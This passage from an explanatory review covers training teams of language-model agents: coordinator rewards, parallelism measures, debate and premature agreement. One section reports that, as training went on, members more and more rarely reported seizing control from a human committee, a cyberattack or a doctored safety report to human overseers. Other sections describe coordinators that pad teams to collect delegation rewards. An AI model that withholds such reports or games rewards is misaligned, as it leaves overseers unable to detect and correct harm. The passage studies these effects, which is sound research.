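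| SWE-Bench Pro V2, hard (coding) | 27.5 | 35.3 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
| **Average of 14** | **52.2** | **56.7** | **57.2** | **56.3** | **55.9** | **55.5** |

On the proofs, the eight-specialist organisation scored 39.0% and a single member with the same number of tokens scored 38.8%, so teamwork added almost nothing beyond the extra text. Dividing the work helped more clearly on JobBench. The organisation did worse on the two coding tests, by six tasks out of 89 on one and two out of 51 on the other, but with only one run per task, differences this small could be due to chance.

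The earlier figure of about four fifths for the single member's share of the gain covers only the 11 benchmarks on which the organisation beat the member working alone. Over all 14 benchmarks, the organisation gained 4.1 points and the single member with matched tokens gained 3.7, about nine tenths as much.

The organisation's speed advantage is larger. Zarov and colleagues calculated how long each system would take at a fixed writing speed, excluding delays from busy servers. A proof took the organisation 48 minutes and took the single member with matched tokens 132 minutes. Across 12 benchmarks, the single member took about three times as long as the organisation, and the eight separate attempts took about 1.8 times as long. On EdgeBench, a set of research and engineering tasks lasting up to 12 hours, organisations with up to two or four specialists overtook the single member after about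 0.4 hours. They finished only 0.7 and 1.3 points ahead, and the eight-specialist organisation finished slightly behind.

The researchers did not have enough compute to train a single model on the same environments with the same training budget. Their results show that organisations are faster than the model working alone, but not that training a team was the best use of that budget.

### How the organisation changed

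During training, the agent the paper calls the CEO hired more agents to lead and to check work. In software-building environments, the share of hires called Lead Engineer rose from about 1% to 11%. These leads mostly built things themselves. They made twice as many tool calls that produced work as other specialists did, and spent 6.5% of their calls on coordination, compared with 31% for the others. The other specialists read the lead's log 15 times as often as they read each other's.

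The opening plans changed to match. Early on, 71% of them divided the program into components for different members to write, but by the end only 36% did. The share of plans in which one member builds while others test and review rose from 22% to 49%.

Peer review also became more common, rising from 40% of rollouts to 67% by the end. In one proof task, a reviewer refuted a teammate's lemma with a counterexample. The team then submitted another member's proof instead and received full marks. In a chemistry task, however, a reviewer mistook a four-atom ring for a three-atom ring, and the member it was correcting had to point out the error. The number of reviews therefore does not measure how much checking helped.

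The share of working time that team members spent coordinating rose from 12% when the CEO could hire one specialist to 30% when it could hire eight. Rollouts with almost no coordination scored below average for their task, and so did those that spent more than 40% of their time coordinating. Harder tasks may require more coordination, so this pattern doesn't show that too much coordination caused the low scores.

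### Fewer reports to human overseers

Zarov and colleagues tested whether members would do something harmful and whether they would report it to a human. They ran each of three scenarios 30 times at each of ten points in training:

| Scenario | Harmful action | Reporting at step 50 | Reporting later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking control from a human committee | No member did | Every run | At most 7% of runs from step 100 |
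| Joining a cyberattack under peer pressure | No member did | 77% of runs | 0 to 3% of runs from step 150 |
| Signing a doctored safety report | At least 99% refused | 68% of engineers | 36 to 38% at steps 165–170, then 53% at step 200 |

The members usually still recognised the problem in their reasoning, although at step 200 at least one member considered alerting the evaluators in only 70% of the cyberattack runs. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded members for telling anyone outside the organisation, but they did not check this. They also did not run the same tests on a model trained alone, so it is unclear whether the shared reward contributed to the decline.

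The model also played a public goods game, in which each player decides how much of its own money to put into a common fund. Average contributions reached 81% at step 100, dropped to 31% at step 150 and recovered to between 50% and 53% by the end. When players could punish each other, contributions stayed between 94% and 97%. Training on a team reward evidently did not make members cooperate under all incentives. A developer who later gives them private rewards should test for free-riding again.

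### Did any members become lazy?

In their analysis and limitations, Zarov and colleagues do not measure how many specialists were idle or redundant. They also do not compare their shared advantage with individual credit in an otherwise identical training run. They acknowledge that a shared advantage can overvalue some members' work and undervalue others'. The model improved without individual credit, so individual credit was not necessary for useful learning, but it might have produced a better team or an equally good one with fewer rollouts.

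Raising the limit from two specialists to eight barely changed the average benchmark score, which went from 56.7% to 56.3%. The additional specialists may have been idle, or the overhead of coordinating them may have cancelled out the benefit of their work. The CEO also didn't always hire as many specialists as it could.

Code output is another rough indicator. In long training tasks, the number of lines of code grew as *N*^0.41, where *N* is the number of specialists. At that rate, eight specialists would write about 2.3 times as much code as one, so each would write about 30% as much as a single specialist. Many of these tasks had a fixed target, however. On open-ended tasks the exponent was 0.66, so each of the eight would write about half as much as a single specialist. Testers and reviewers can also be useful without writing much code.

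The harness, the software that runs the organisation, already records much of what a better test would need. It counts each specialist's turns so that the CEO can tell a quiet worker from an idle one. At the end, the CEO must review every specialist's work and score it from 0 to 10. Researchers could use these records to find specialists who may have contributed little, then rerun the task with those specialists removed or replaced to see whether the result changes.

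### When a shared reward is likely to be enough

The solver in ReMA became lazy when it shared a reward with the planner. Its training differed from Avalon-M1's in many ways:

| | ReMA | Avalon-M1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model in the main results | 7 billion parameters | 120 billion, 12 billion active |
| Work | Mathematics problems a planner may solve alone | Many long jobs with parts that members can do in parallel |
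| Order | Planner and solver take turns | Members work at the same time |
| Score | Right or wrong final answer | Often measures partial progress |
| Limit | Number and length of turns | Time |
| Team size | Always two | Penalty for hiring too few |

None of the studies varies these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which matter most. Large models are probably not always necessary, since the shared reward largely eliminated silent members in Jha and colleagues' number task with models of only 0.6 billion parameters. In that task, each member held information the others could not get elsewhere.

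If a planner can solve the whole problem alone and has no deadline, the solver's effort makes no difference, and a larger batch would only confirm this more precisely. The trainer would do better to give the solver information or tools that the planner lacks, or to set a deadline that the planner cannot meet alone.

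## Coordinators that do not delegate, or delegate without need

A coordinator decides how much the other members work, so a badly trained coordinator can leave the rest of the team idle. In **serial collapse**, the coordinator does the whole task alone even though it could start workers that would help. In **spurious parallelism**, it starts workers that add nothing, because the trainer rewards it for starting them. Both terms appear in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's technical report on a model that learned to start and direct its own workers. Zhang considers the model the clearest public example of a trained coordinator, but notes that nobody has independently reproduced the company's figures.

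### Why a coordinator keeps the work to itself

Serial collapse can arise the same way a lazy solver does. The coordinator's first attempts to delegate may do worse than working alone, because its instructions are vague and it combines the workers' findings badly. Training then makes delegation rarer before the coordinator has had enough practice to do it well.

Once delegation is rare, training is unlikely to bring it back. Moonshot's algorithm, like GRPO, compares each rollout with the average for the same task. If the coordinator delegates in 1% of rollouts, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no delegation, and those groups provide no information about whether delegating helps.

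Working alone is sometimes the right choice, for example when each step depends on the one before. A tester can check whether it is by running the same tasks with delegation forbidden and with delegation required. If the coordinator does better when it must delegate but still works alone when it can choose, it has collapsed. If it does worse when it must delegate, the task may not suit a team, or the coordinator may never have learned to divide work. Giving the workers a hand-written division of the task helps distinguish these two explanations.

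### Kimi K2.5's three rewards

Moonshot trains the coordinator and freezes the workers, which are copies of the model saved earlier in training. The coordinator receives their output as input, like a search result, and training never reinforces the workers' text. According to *Kimi K2.5*, this avoids unstable training and uncertainty about which agent deserves credit for a result. To save compute, Moonshot starts with small workers and switches to larger ones later.

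The coordinator's reward has three terms:

reward = *λ*₁ × parallel + *λ*₂ × finish + performance.

The performance term scores the final result. The parallel term rewards the coordinator for starting workers, so that it delegates often enough to learn how. That reward alone would encourage spurious parallelism, so the finish term rewards the share of subtasks that the workers complete. Moonshot gradually reduces the weights *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ to zero, leaving only the performance term.

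The weights have to fall because a coordinator may otherwise keep starting workers it doesn't need. Suppose it scores 0.70 alone and 0.68 with needless workers, whose output distracts it. A bonus of 0.10 for delegating raises its reward with workers to 0.78, and working alone gives a higher reward only once the bonus is below 0.02. But if the bonus disappears too early, the coordinator may return to working alone before it has learned to delegate well. Removing the bonus also gives it no reason to stop using needless workers if they don't lower its score.

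The finish term may also be easy to satisfy. A coordinator could ask ten workers to restate the question, and all ten would finish. The term would then discourage impossible subtasks but not useless ones. How well it works depends on how Moonshot decides whether a subtask is complete.

### Counting critical steps

Moonshot also limits the length of an episode, which it measures in critical steps. It divides the episode into stages. In stage *t*, the coordinator takes *S*ₘₐᵢₙ steps, usually one, and any workers it starts run at the same time. The stage lasts as long as its slowest worker, so

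critical steps = sum over all stages of (*S*ₘₐᵢₙ + steps taken by the slowest worker).

Suppose a task needs 40 steps of searching, 18 steps of checking and one step of writing up. A balanced team splits the search among four workers and the checking among three. A coordinator could pad the team by giving one worker the whole search, another all the checking, and five others one-step jobs. It could also pad the team by keeping the balanced workers and adding six more who each spend five steps repeating searches.

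| Arrangement | Searching | Checking | Writing up | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator alone | 40 | 18 | 1 | 59 | 59 |
| Balanced workers | 1 + 10 | 1 + 6 | 1 | 19 | 61 |
| Padding with errands | 1 + 40 | 1 + 18 | 1 | 61 | 66 |
| Padding with duplicates | 1 + 10 | 1 + 6 | 1 | 19 | 91 |

Under a limit of 30 critical steps, the coordinator would run out of time if it worked alone or gave the team needless errands. The limit therefore discourages serial collapse and one kind of spurious parallelism, but not the duplicates, which add 30 steps of work without lengthening the episode. A trainer would also have to penalize total steps or tokens to discourage those.

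Moonshot chose training tasks that are hard to finish one step at a time, such as searching many independent sources, analysing long documents and downloading large numbers of files. The prompts don't tell the coordinator to work in parallel. During training, accuracy and the number of parallel workers both rose.

### How much Kimi K2.5 gained

*Kimi K2.5* compares the model working alone with the same model directing workers:

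| Test | Alone | With workers |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (hard web research) | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts) | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's in-house test | 41.6% | 58.3% |

Much of the BrowseComp gain may come from keeping each member's context short. A single model that discarded its history when its context grew too long scored 74.9%, a gain of 14.3 points compared with the team's 17.8. Moonshot designed the in-house test to reward parallel work, so a large gain there is less surprising.

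The model also reached a given WideSearch score 3 to 4.5 times faster with workers. Moonshot's launch post on its Kimi website gives the same range as a reduction in critical steps, so the figure may not measure time directly. A team could have up to 100 workers, and these comparisons don't control for total tokens.

According to the launch post, the coordinator could take at most 15 steps on BrowseComp, while each worker could take 100. A coordinator that tried to do the research itself would soon have run out of steps, so the BrowseComp result shows that it can delegate but gives little evidence of whether it delegates at the right times.

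The main text of *Kimi K2.5* does not give the formulas for the parallel and finish terms, their weights, how quickly Moonshot reduced them, or the limits on critical steps during training. It reports no training run that left out one of the terms or that also trained the workers. Another developer could copy the design but would have to find the settings by experiment, without knowing which parts are necessary.

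### DeepSeek's bonus and latency penalty

DeepSeek also rewards delegation, but adds a direct penalty for slowness. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a team mode in which a lead member creates teammates to work on a programming project. Each teammate starts with an empty history or a copy of the lead's. They all edit the same files, message each other and track tasks on a shared board. The lead then tests the combined changes and writes the final answer.

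The reward has a term for task performance, a bonus for delegating and communicating, and a penalty for latency. DeepSeek calculates latency from a record of which events had to wait for which others. It estimates the time for each piece of text from its number of tokens, adds the measured running time of tools, and uses the longest chain of dependent events as the latency. Delays from busy servers therefore affect the penalty less. This measure also penalizes long steps more than short ones, unlike a count of critical steps.

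For example, if the lead plans for 20 seconds, two teammates work in parallel for 100 seconds each, and the lead tests the result for 30 seconds, the latency is 150 seconds. If one teammate can't start its last 40 seconds of work until the other has finished, the latency rises to 190 seconds. The penalty thus encourages the lead to divide the work into parts that teammates can do at the same time.

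The bonus could encourage needless teammates and messages, as could Moonshot's parallel term and the hiring penalty that Zarov and colleagues use. The latency penalty applies to only some of them. A third teammate that spends 60 seconds on useless work finishes before the other two, so it adds nothing to the latency. But the lead's final testing always adds to the latency, so the penalty could push the lead to test less, unless the resulting mistakes lower the performance score enough.

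*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* compares the team with a single member under equal time limits:

| Test | Time limit | Single member | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench | 1 hour | 12.79% | 13.59% |
| ProgramBench | 8 hours | 20.39% | 30.04% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 1 hour | 10.50% | 13.50% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 20 hours | 28.20% | 32.90% |

The ProgramBench figures are the share of attempts that scored at least 95%, from up to 516 attempts per arrangement. The difference at one hour is about four attempts and could easily be chance, but the difference at eight hours is much larger. DeepSeek calls the results preliminary. It compared the best team configuration it had observed with the best single-member baseline, and matched them on time rather than tokens.

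The section on team training doesn't give the weights or the formula for the bonus, or say whether the teammates were trained or only the lead. It also doesn't compare training with and without the bonus. The scores suggest that the team is useful when it has several hours, but they don't show that the bonus is the reason.

### Comparing workers running with time saved

Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, tested ten models as coordinators on 400 tasks of eight kinds. All ten could choose workers from the same pool of six smaller models. The researchers measured two quantities:

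- **parallelism rate**, the average number of workers running at once, counting only the time when at least one is running;
- **parallelism gain**, the total time taken by all model and tool calls, divided by the actual time from start to finish.

Kimi K2.5 had the highest rate but gained no more than Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose rate was slightly lower. Gemini 3 Flash gained the most with only a moderate rate. Kimi K2.5 also ranked ninth of the ten models in average accuracy, at 32.8%, while GPT-5.4 ranked first, at 50.5%.

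This pattern is a reason to suspect spurious parallelism in Kimi K2.5, but it has other possible causes. The rate excludes the time when the coordinator works alone. If four workers each run for 10 minutes in parallel and the coordinator then spends 20 minutes combining their findings, the rate is 4 but the gain is only (40 + 20) / 30 = 2, even if all four workers were useful.

The gain has a more serious weakness as a test for padding. A useless worker's calls count toward the total time, so they can raise the gain without saving any time. This becomes clear when both measures are applied to the earlier example, assuming that every step takes equally long:

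| Arrangement | Workers started | Parallelism rate | Parallelism gain | Speed compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced workers | 7 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.1 times |
| Padding with errands | 7 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.97 times |
| Padding with duplicates | 13 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 3.1 times |

The errands produce a low rate despite seven workers. The duplicates raise both of SwarmBench's measures but save no time. Only a comparison with the coordinator working alone reveals this, so a tester should also time it alone on the same tasks. If the rate is far above the real speed-up, the tester can remove workers and see whether the team gets slower or less accurate. Duplicates that catch each other's mistakes may be worth keeping even if they save no time.

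SwarmBench can't detect a coordinator that does everything itself, because Gao and colleagues did not let the coordinators use tools or answer alone. They compared one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without a team. On writing long documents, it scored 26.2% alone, 31.3% alone with the team's budget, and 40.5% as a coordinator. On finding the causes of software failures, it scored 3.2% alone and 2.0% as a coordinator, so delegation did not help there. Some of the gain on long documents may come from the different abilities of its workers, which included other companies' models.

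### What freezing the workers gives up

Freezing the workers prevents them from becoming lazy during training and gives the coordinator stable partners to learn with. It doesn't fully solve the coordinator's own credit problem, because a sensible division of the task still receives a low score if one worker fails.

The main drawback of freezing the workers is that they can't improve. They don't learn to report their findings more clearly, ask about a vague instruction or avoid repeating each other's work. The coordinator has to compensate, often by starting more workers. Suppose a task has four parts, and a frozen worker gets each part right 60% of the time. With one worker per part, the team gets all four right in only 0.6⁴ = 13% of cases. With two workers per part, and a coordinator that can recognise a right answer, this rises to 0.84⁴ = 50%, if the workers' mistakes are independent. The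 extra workers are useful here only because the original ones are weak, and training each worker to be right 80% of the time would give 0.8⁴ = 41% with half as many workers.

A coordinator may also adapt to its particular workers. Kimi K2.5 scored 79.0% on WideSearch with copies of itself as workers, but only 12.1% on the 50 WideSearch tasks in SwarmBench. Weaker workers explain part of the drop, but GPT-5.4 scored 38.7% with the same workers. The two tests also used different instructions and rules for the coordinator, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing workers. The drop is still a good reason to retest a coordinator whenever its workers change.

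Zarov and colleagues trained every member of a large team, so freezing the workers is not always necessary for stable training. Neither they nor Moonshot compared the two approaches on the same tasks. As a compromise, a trainer could alternate, as Wan and colleagues did with their planner and solver, first training the coordinator with frozen workers and then training the workers on the subtasks it assigns. Failed runs can help a trainer decide whether to do this. If the workers usually fail at clear and sensible subtasks, training only the coordinator further is unlikely to help much.

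## Telling premature agreement from useful agreement

A team's rate of agreement is a poor guide to its quality and can rise while accuracy falls. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran teams of ten copies of one small model. Discussion raised agreement to as much as 90.1%, while accuracy fell below that of comparison runs without discussion. Agreement can also rise simply because more answers are readable, since a program can only match answers it can read. In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), training that favored consensus raised the share of unanimous teams from 13.4% to 43.4%, but it also cut unreadable answers from 11% to 0.6%.

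### Counting majorities before and after

A tester can learn more by comparing the members' answers before and after they talk:

1. Every member answers alone, and the tester records the answers.
2. The members discuss the question for a fixed number of rounds.
3. The tester records their answers again.
4. The tester checks both majority answers against the correct one.

Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, did this with three copies of GLM-4.6 and 200 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test:

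| | Right majority after | Wrong majority after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right majority before** | 146 kept | 6 lost | 152 |
| **Wrong majority before** | 5 repaired | 43 left wrong | 48 |

The discussion changed the result on 11 questions, correcting 5 answers and making 6 wrong. Accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 75.5%, a net loss of one question, so someone looking at accuracy alone would think the discussion had almost no effect. The difference between 6 and 5 could easily be chance.

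The team lost 6 of 152 right majorities (3.9%) and repaired 5 of 48 wrong ones (10.4%). It lost more than it repaired only because it started with three times as many right majorities. If *p* is the share of majorities that start out right, discussion helps when

(1 − *p*) × 10.4% > *p* × 3.9%,

which means when *p* is below about 73%. This is only a rough guide, because the two rates would probably change on easier or harder questions.

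The rate at which members revise their answers can't replace this count. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate, but Llama teams lost 8.46% of their correct majorities, compared with 2.15% for Sonnet teams.

Ties, where three members give three different answers and there is no majority, should be counted separately. Li and colleagues' main analysis took the alphabetically first answer in these cases, but a later experiment counted ties separately. In that experiment, teams of R1-Distill-Llama-8B had a correct majority on 472 of 1,000 questions both before and after discussion. They lost 87 correct majorities and corrected only 42 wrong ones, so at least 45 questions that began as ties must have ended with the right answer.

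### What it would cost to stop the discussion

Li and colleagues also calculated what would have happened without discussion by replacing the final answer in each of 6,525 saved debates among copies of four open models with the initial majority answer. This would have prevented 251 losses but forfeited 804 repairs, leaving 553 fewer right answers and lowering accuracy by about 8.5 percentage points. A developer who counted only the losses might have concluded that discussion was harmful and stopped it, making the teams much less accurate. Stopping every discussion would be worthwhile only if losing a right answer were at least 3.2 times (804/251) as bad as missing a repair.

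The 804 repairs probably include many ties that members settled. The alphabetical rule often counted a three-way split as a wrong majority, so members could be credited with a "repair" when there was no majority to overturn.

Discussions worth stopping are also hard to identify. Most losses (149 of 253 in a slightly larger set) began in the first round, but early disagreement also preceded repairs. Li and colleagues tested a rule that restored the initial majority whenever the first round changed it. In a separate set of 1,255 debates, the rule prevented 74 losses and 56 repairs. The entire net gain came from four model runs with unusually many losses. In the other runs, the rule prevented 7 repairs and no losses.

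Whether discussion helps more often than it hurts depends on the task. Across six sets of questions, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that discussion corrected a wrong majority in 20.73% of debates and lost a correct one in 3.62%. On questions of ethical judgment, it corrected a wrong majority in only 3.25% of debates and lost a correct one in 12.25%. The largest gain was on the medical questions of MedQA, where discussion corrected a wrong majority in 56.19% of debates. But the initial majority was right in only 7.2% of the MedQA debates, which is worse than random guessing would normally do on multiple-choice questions. Missing or unreadable first answers may therefore explain many of the corrections.

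Debate can also spoil more individual answers than it corrects. According to *HCP-MAD* (2026), a standard debate on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, turned 14.85% of answers from right to wrong and 6.11% from wrong to right. A tester therefore has to count both changes on the kind of task the team will do.

A team can also abandon a wrong majority answer for another wrong one, so *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) tracks whether the only member with the right answer persuades anyone else. Pitre and colleagues found that a correct minority changed the final answer in 5.78% of debates and failed to in 13.50%.

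### Comparing discussion with private revision

Members also change their answers when they think again on their own, so the count alone cannot show what discussion added. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran a control in which each member saw only the question and its own last answer, for as many rounds as in the discussion. They tested three models with 8 to 10 billion parameters, and each team was three copies of one model.

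Discussion beat the initial vote by 1.2 percentage points with two of the models and by a statistically inconclusive 0.5 points with the third. Unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after discussion than after private revision. After twelve rounds of discussion, 94 to 99% of initially divided teams were unanimous, compared with about 36% under private revision. When a two-to-one split became unanimous, the team settled on the initial majority's answer in 73 to 83% of cases. Unanimity in these teams therefore adds little information to the initial two-to-one vote.

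To find out when members changed their answers, Batra and colleagues made them answer immediately after reading the others' messages. With Qwen3.5-9B, this immediate answer matched the member's eventual new answer in 65.4% of cases where the member changed its answer, compared with 22.3% under private revision. Many members had evidently switched before writing any reasoning. The reasoning in the messages influenced them about twice as much as the bare answers did, so they were not just copying answers.

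Agents that agree prematurely can still reach the right answer. Pitre and colleagues identified premature agreement in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. A language model assigned these labels, so the exact rates are uncertain.

It is unclear whether discussion produces more right answers than private revision. Li and colleagues found private revision 1.44 to 4.81 points less accurate across 12 comparisons when they counted ties as wrong. When they gave ties partial credit, private revision ranged from 1.62 points less accurate to 0.38 points more accurate. Much of the benefit of discussion may therefore come from breaking ties. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that discussion was no more accurate than private revision and used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

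### When not to accept an agreement

A team can save time by stopping as soon as its members agree, but it then also accepts any wrong answer they agree on. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, tested this rule with a team of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B on eight subjects from MMLU-Pro. The members answered once alone and then up to three more times after reading each other's responses. When they agreed before the final round, they were right 94.9% of the time in mathematics but only 67.9% of the time in law.

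Agreement was less reliable when it followed a dispute. Members initially disagreed on 1,963 of the 4,158 questions, and 469 of these (23.9%) ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. Of the 2,195 questions on which they agreed from the start, 117 (5.3%) ended that way. Disputed questions are probably harder, so this does not show that discussion caused the errors. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers a useful measure, the share of agreements formed from initial disagreement that are correct. For Wang and colleagues' team, this comes to about 75%.

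Wang and colleagues then used a statistical method called conformal prediction to decide which answers to accept:

1. Each member gives every option a probability, and a program averages them.
2. On practice questions with known answers, the program records the average probability of the right option.
3. It sets a cutoff that about 95% of these probabilities reach. With 99 practice questions, the cutoff is the 95th highest.
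4. For a new question, it keeps every option whose average probability reaches the cutoff.
5. If one option remains, the team acts on it. If several remain, a person chooses among them, and if none remains, a person reviews the whole question.

Suppose all three members choose option A, and their average probability for option B is 0.01. In law, the cutoff after the final round was 0.003, so the program would keep B and call in a person. In mathematics, the cutoff was 0.26, so it would accept A.

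The options kept include the right one for at least 95% of new questions on average, as long as the new questions resemble the practice questions and the developer chooses the round in advance. The guarantee doesn't cover a team that stops at the first round that leaves only one option, and it doesn't mean that a single remaining option is right 95% of the time.

After the final round, the test flagged 81.9% of the 586 wrong agreements and 31.9% of the 3,434 right ones. A person checking the flagged cases would have to review about 39% of all agreements. About 4.3% of the remaining agreements would be wrong, compared with 14.6% of all agreements. The test barely distinguished right from wrong in law, where it flagged 97.5% of wrong agreements and 95.9% of right ones. In mathematics, it flagged only 4 of 35 wrong agreements.

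A simpler rule, which accepted an answer only if its average probability was at least 95%, did about as well. It flagged 79.4% of wrong agreements and 26.8% of right ones, but it offers no guarantee and does not give the reviewer a shortlist.

### The same answer for different reasons

Members can give the same answer for incompatible reasons. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives the example of three members that all recommend atropine for a slow heartbeat. One member's explanation is that the drug stimulates β₁ receptors, another's is that it blocks M₂ receptors, and the third's is that it inhibits an enzyme. Only the second is correct, so the other two members reached the right treatment through mistakes that could lead them to wrong answers on related questions.

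To detect such cases, Wang and Yang split the explanations of members who share the majority answer into steps. They match each step with the closest one in another member's explanation, then use one model to detect contradictions and another to score similarity of meaning. The table shows the results for three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B before and after one round of debate:

| Test | Contradictions before | Contradictions after | Similarity before | Similarity after |
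|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 10.4% | 3.5% | 0.801 | 0.787 |
| MedThink-Bench | 14.4% | 5.4% | 0.801 | 0.769 |

Wang and Yang call this combination of fewer contradictions and less similar reasoning the consistency illusion. On a score that combines the two, debate differed negligibly from independent voting on MedQA. On MedThink-Bench, another set of medical questions, debate scored 0.30 standard deviations lower than voting with Qwen and 1.32 lower with Llama 3.3 70B.

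The fall in contradictions may not be real, because the measure leaves out questions with no majority answer. After debate, about 15% of MedQA questions and 14% of MedThink-Bench questions had no majority answer, up from 0.4% and 5.6%. When Wang and Yang made the worst-case assumption about these questions, contradictions were more common after debate than under independent voting.

They also argue that the lower combined score is robust because it stays low when they give the missing questions poor scores. But poor scores can only lower the average further, so a proper check would assume good ones. The fall on MedThink-Bench is probably real, because the missing questions would have to average about 0.99 out of 1 to cancel it. On MedQA, an average of 0.91 would be enough, so the fall there is less certain.

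Different reasoning can strengthen agreement, because two sound arguments support an answer better than one argument repeated. Wang and Yang examined the 50 right answers on MedQA with the lowest combined scores after debate. In 23, members had used different arguments that did not contradict each other. In 11, a member adopted the majority answer without giving any reasoning, which is more worrying.

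Wang and Yang also prompted members to name the medical fact behind each claim and respond to specific claims from others. This raised similarity to about 0.91 on both tests, but accuracy was 2.4 points lower with Qwen and 6.0 points lower with Llama, though neither difference was statistically significant. Training for similar reasoning is therefore a poor substitute for training for correctness.

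### Using the count on a trained team

The studies of majority changes, consensus stopping and the consistency illusion all used prompted models. They provide measures and a starting point for studying trained teams, but no evidence that joint training causes premature agreement. To check for this, a trainer can repeat the four-way count on the same held-out questions as training proceeds. Rising unanimity is a warning sign if the team also abandons a larger share of its correct majorities or corrects a smaller share of its wrong ones.

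These shares are more informative than the net effect. Suppose training improved the GLM-4.6 team's first answers until 176 of its 200 initial majorities were right, and the loss and repair rates stayed the same. The team would lose about 7 correct majorities and repair 2 or 3 wrong ones. The net loss would grow from one question to 4 or 5, even though the members were no worse at discussing.

Training could also make the first answers worse. If only the final answer earns a reward, a member may put less work into its first one. This would create more wrong majorities for the discussion to correct, making the discussion look more useful than it is. The trainer can check for this by comparing the accuracy of the members' first answers before and after training.

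## Training a team to discuss without rewarding agreement for itself

Rewarding team members for agreeing can teach them to copy each other instead of discussing the question, even if the trainer meant the reward to help them settle their disagreements.

### When copying a confident peer pays

Suppose a member has an answer with a 60% chance of being right. A confident peer has a different answer with a 30% chance of being right, and nothing will change the peer's mind. The member can keep its own answer or copy the peer's. Its expected reward depends on what the trainer pays for:

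| Reward | Keep own answer | Copy the peer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for agreeing | 0 | 1 |
| 1 for agreeing on the right answer | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 for giving the right answer | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1 for correcting a wrong answer, −1 for abandoning a right one | 0 | −0.3 |

Rewarding only correct agreement is not enough to stop the copying, because the two members can only agree on the peer's answer. It works better if the peer can be persuaded. If the peer adopts the member's answer with probability *r*, the member earns 0.6*r* by keeping its own. Once *r* exceeds 50%, that is more than the 0.3 it earns by copying. The consensus reward in the COSAC experiment, which favored agreement on the right answer, has the same weakness when some members never change their answers.

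The last two rewards favor whichever answer is more likely to be right, so they would also favor copying if the peer had the better answer. Adding a bonus for agreement can undo this preference for accuracy. If a right answer earns 1 and agreeing earns a bonus above 0.3, copying again has the higher expected reward.

### The case for training on the majority answer

*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* nevertheless reports large gains from training on agreement. Its method, MACA (Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment), needs no answer key. Three copies of a small model answer a question, read each other's reasoning and answer again. MACA treats the final responses that reached the majority answer as good examples and the rest as bad examples.

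The researchers tried imitating the majority responses, and using GRPO with a reward of 1 for matching the majority answer. They also tried two methods that learn from both good and bad examples, DPO (direct preference optimization) and KTO, which doesn't need the examples in pairs. For a pair of responses, the DPO loss is

loss = −log *σ*(*β* × (*m* − *d*)),

where *m* and *d* are the changes in the log-probabilities of the majority and dissenting responses since training began. The function *σ* converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and *β* was 0.1. The loss falls as the majority response becomes more likely relative to the dissenting one. Both responses follow the peers' earlier messages, so the model also learns how to use what it reads.

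This can improve accuracy because the majority is usually a better guide than the dissenters. In a sample of 742 problems, majority responses were right 68.0% of the time and minority responses 28.1%. The table shows the accuracy of the team's vote after discussion:

| Model and test | Untrained | Imitation | GRPO | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B, GSM8K | 49.6% | 50.5% | 54.1% | 63.1% | 58.5% |
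| Llama 3B, MathQA | 21.6% | 40.1% | 48.7% | 64.0% | 63.1% |
| Phi 4B, GSM8K | 79.6% | 78.9% | 82.7% | 82.5% | 84.7% |
| Llama 8B, MATH | 32.8% | 34.1% | 45.9% | 53.9% | 59.7% |

Majority labels often worked about as well as correct ones. With DPO on Llama 8B, majority labels gave 60.8% on MATH and correct labels gave 61.8%. On GSM8K, majority labels gave 83.0% and correct labels gave 81.6%.

Some, but not all, of the improvement comes from learning to finish within the limit of 256 tokens per response. When the researchers tested Llama 3B alone with 512 tokens, its gain on MATH shrank from 21.2 points to 6.4, and its gain of 10.8 points on GSM8K disappeared. Qwen 2B, however, kept 24.6 of its 27.8 points on GSM8K with 512 tokens.

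### Did wrong agreement rise too?

Training Qwen 2B with MACA on GSM8K produced the rise in unanimous teams mentioned in the previous section, from 13.4% to 43.4%. The paper's discussion of this rise does not include the number of unanimous answers that were wrong. If unanimous answers were as reliable after training as before, unanimous wrong answers became 3.2 times as common. To prevent any increase, the error rate among unanimous answers had to fall by at least 69%. The team's accuracy did improve, but we can't infer from that whether the error rate fell that far.

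In fact, accuracy and wrong agreement can rise together. Suppose three copies answer independently, and each question has one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. On 70% of questions each copy is right 60% of the time, and on the other 30% it is right only 40% of the time. Training on the majority pushes the copies toward the more common answer to each question. If it continues until they always give that answer, the results are:

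| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 56% | 70% |
| All three agree | 28% | 100% |
| All three agree on a wrong answer | 11% | 30% |

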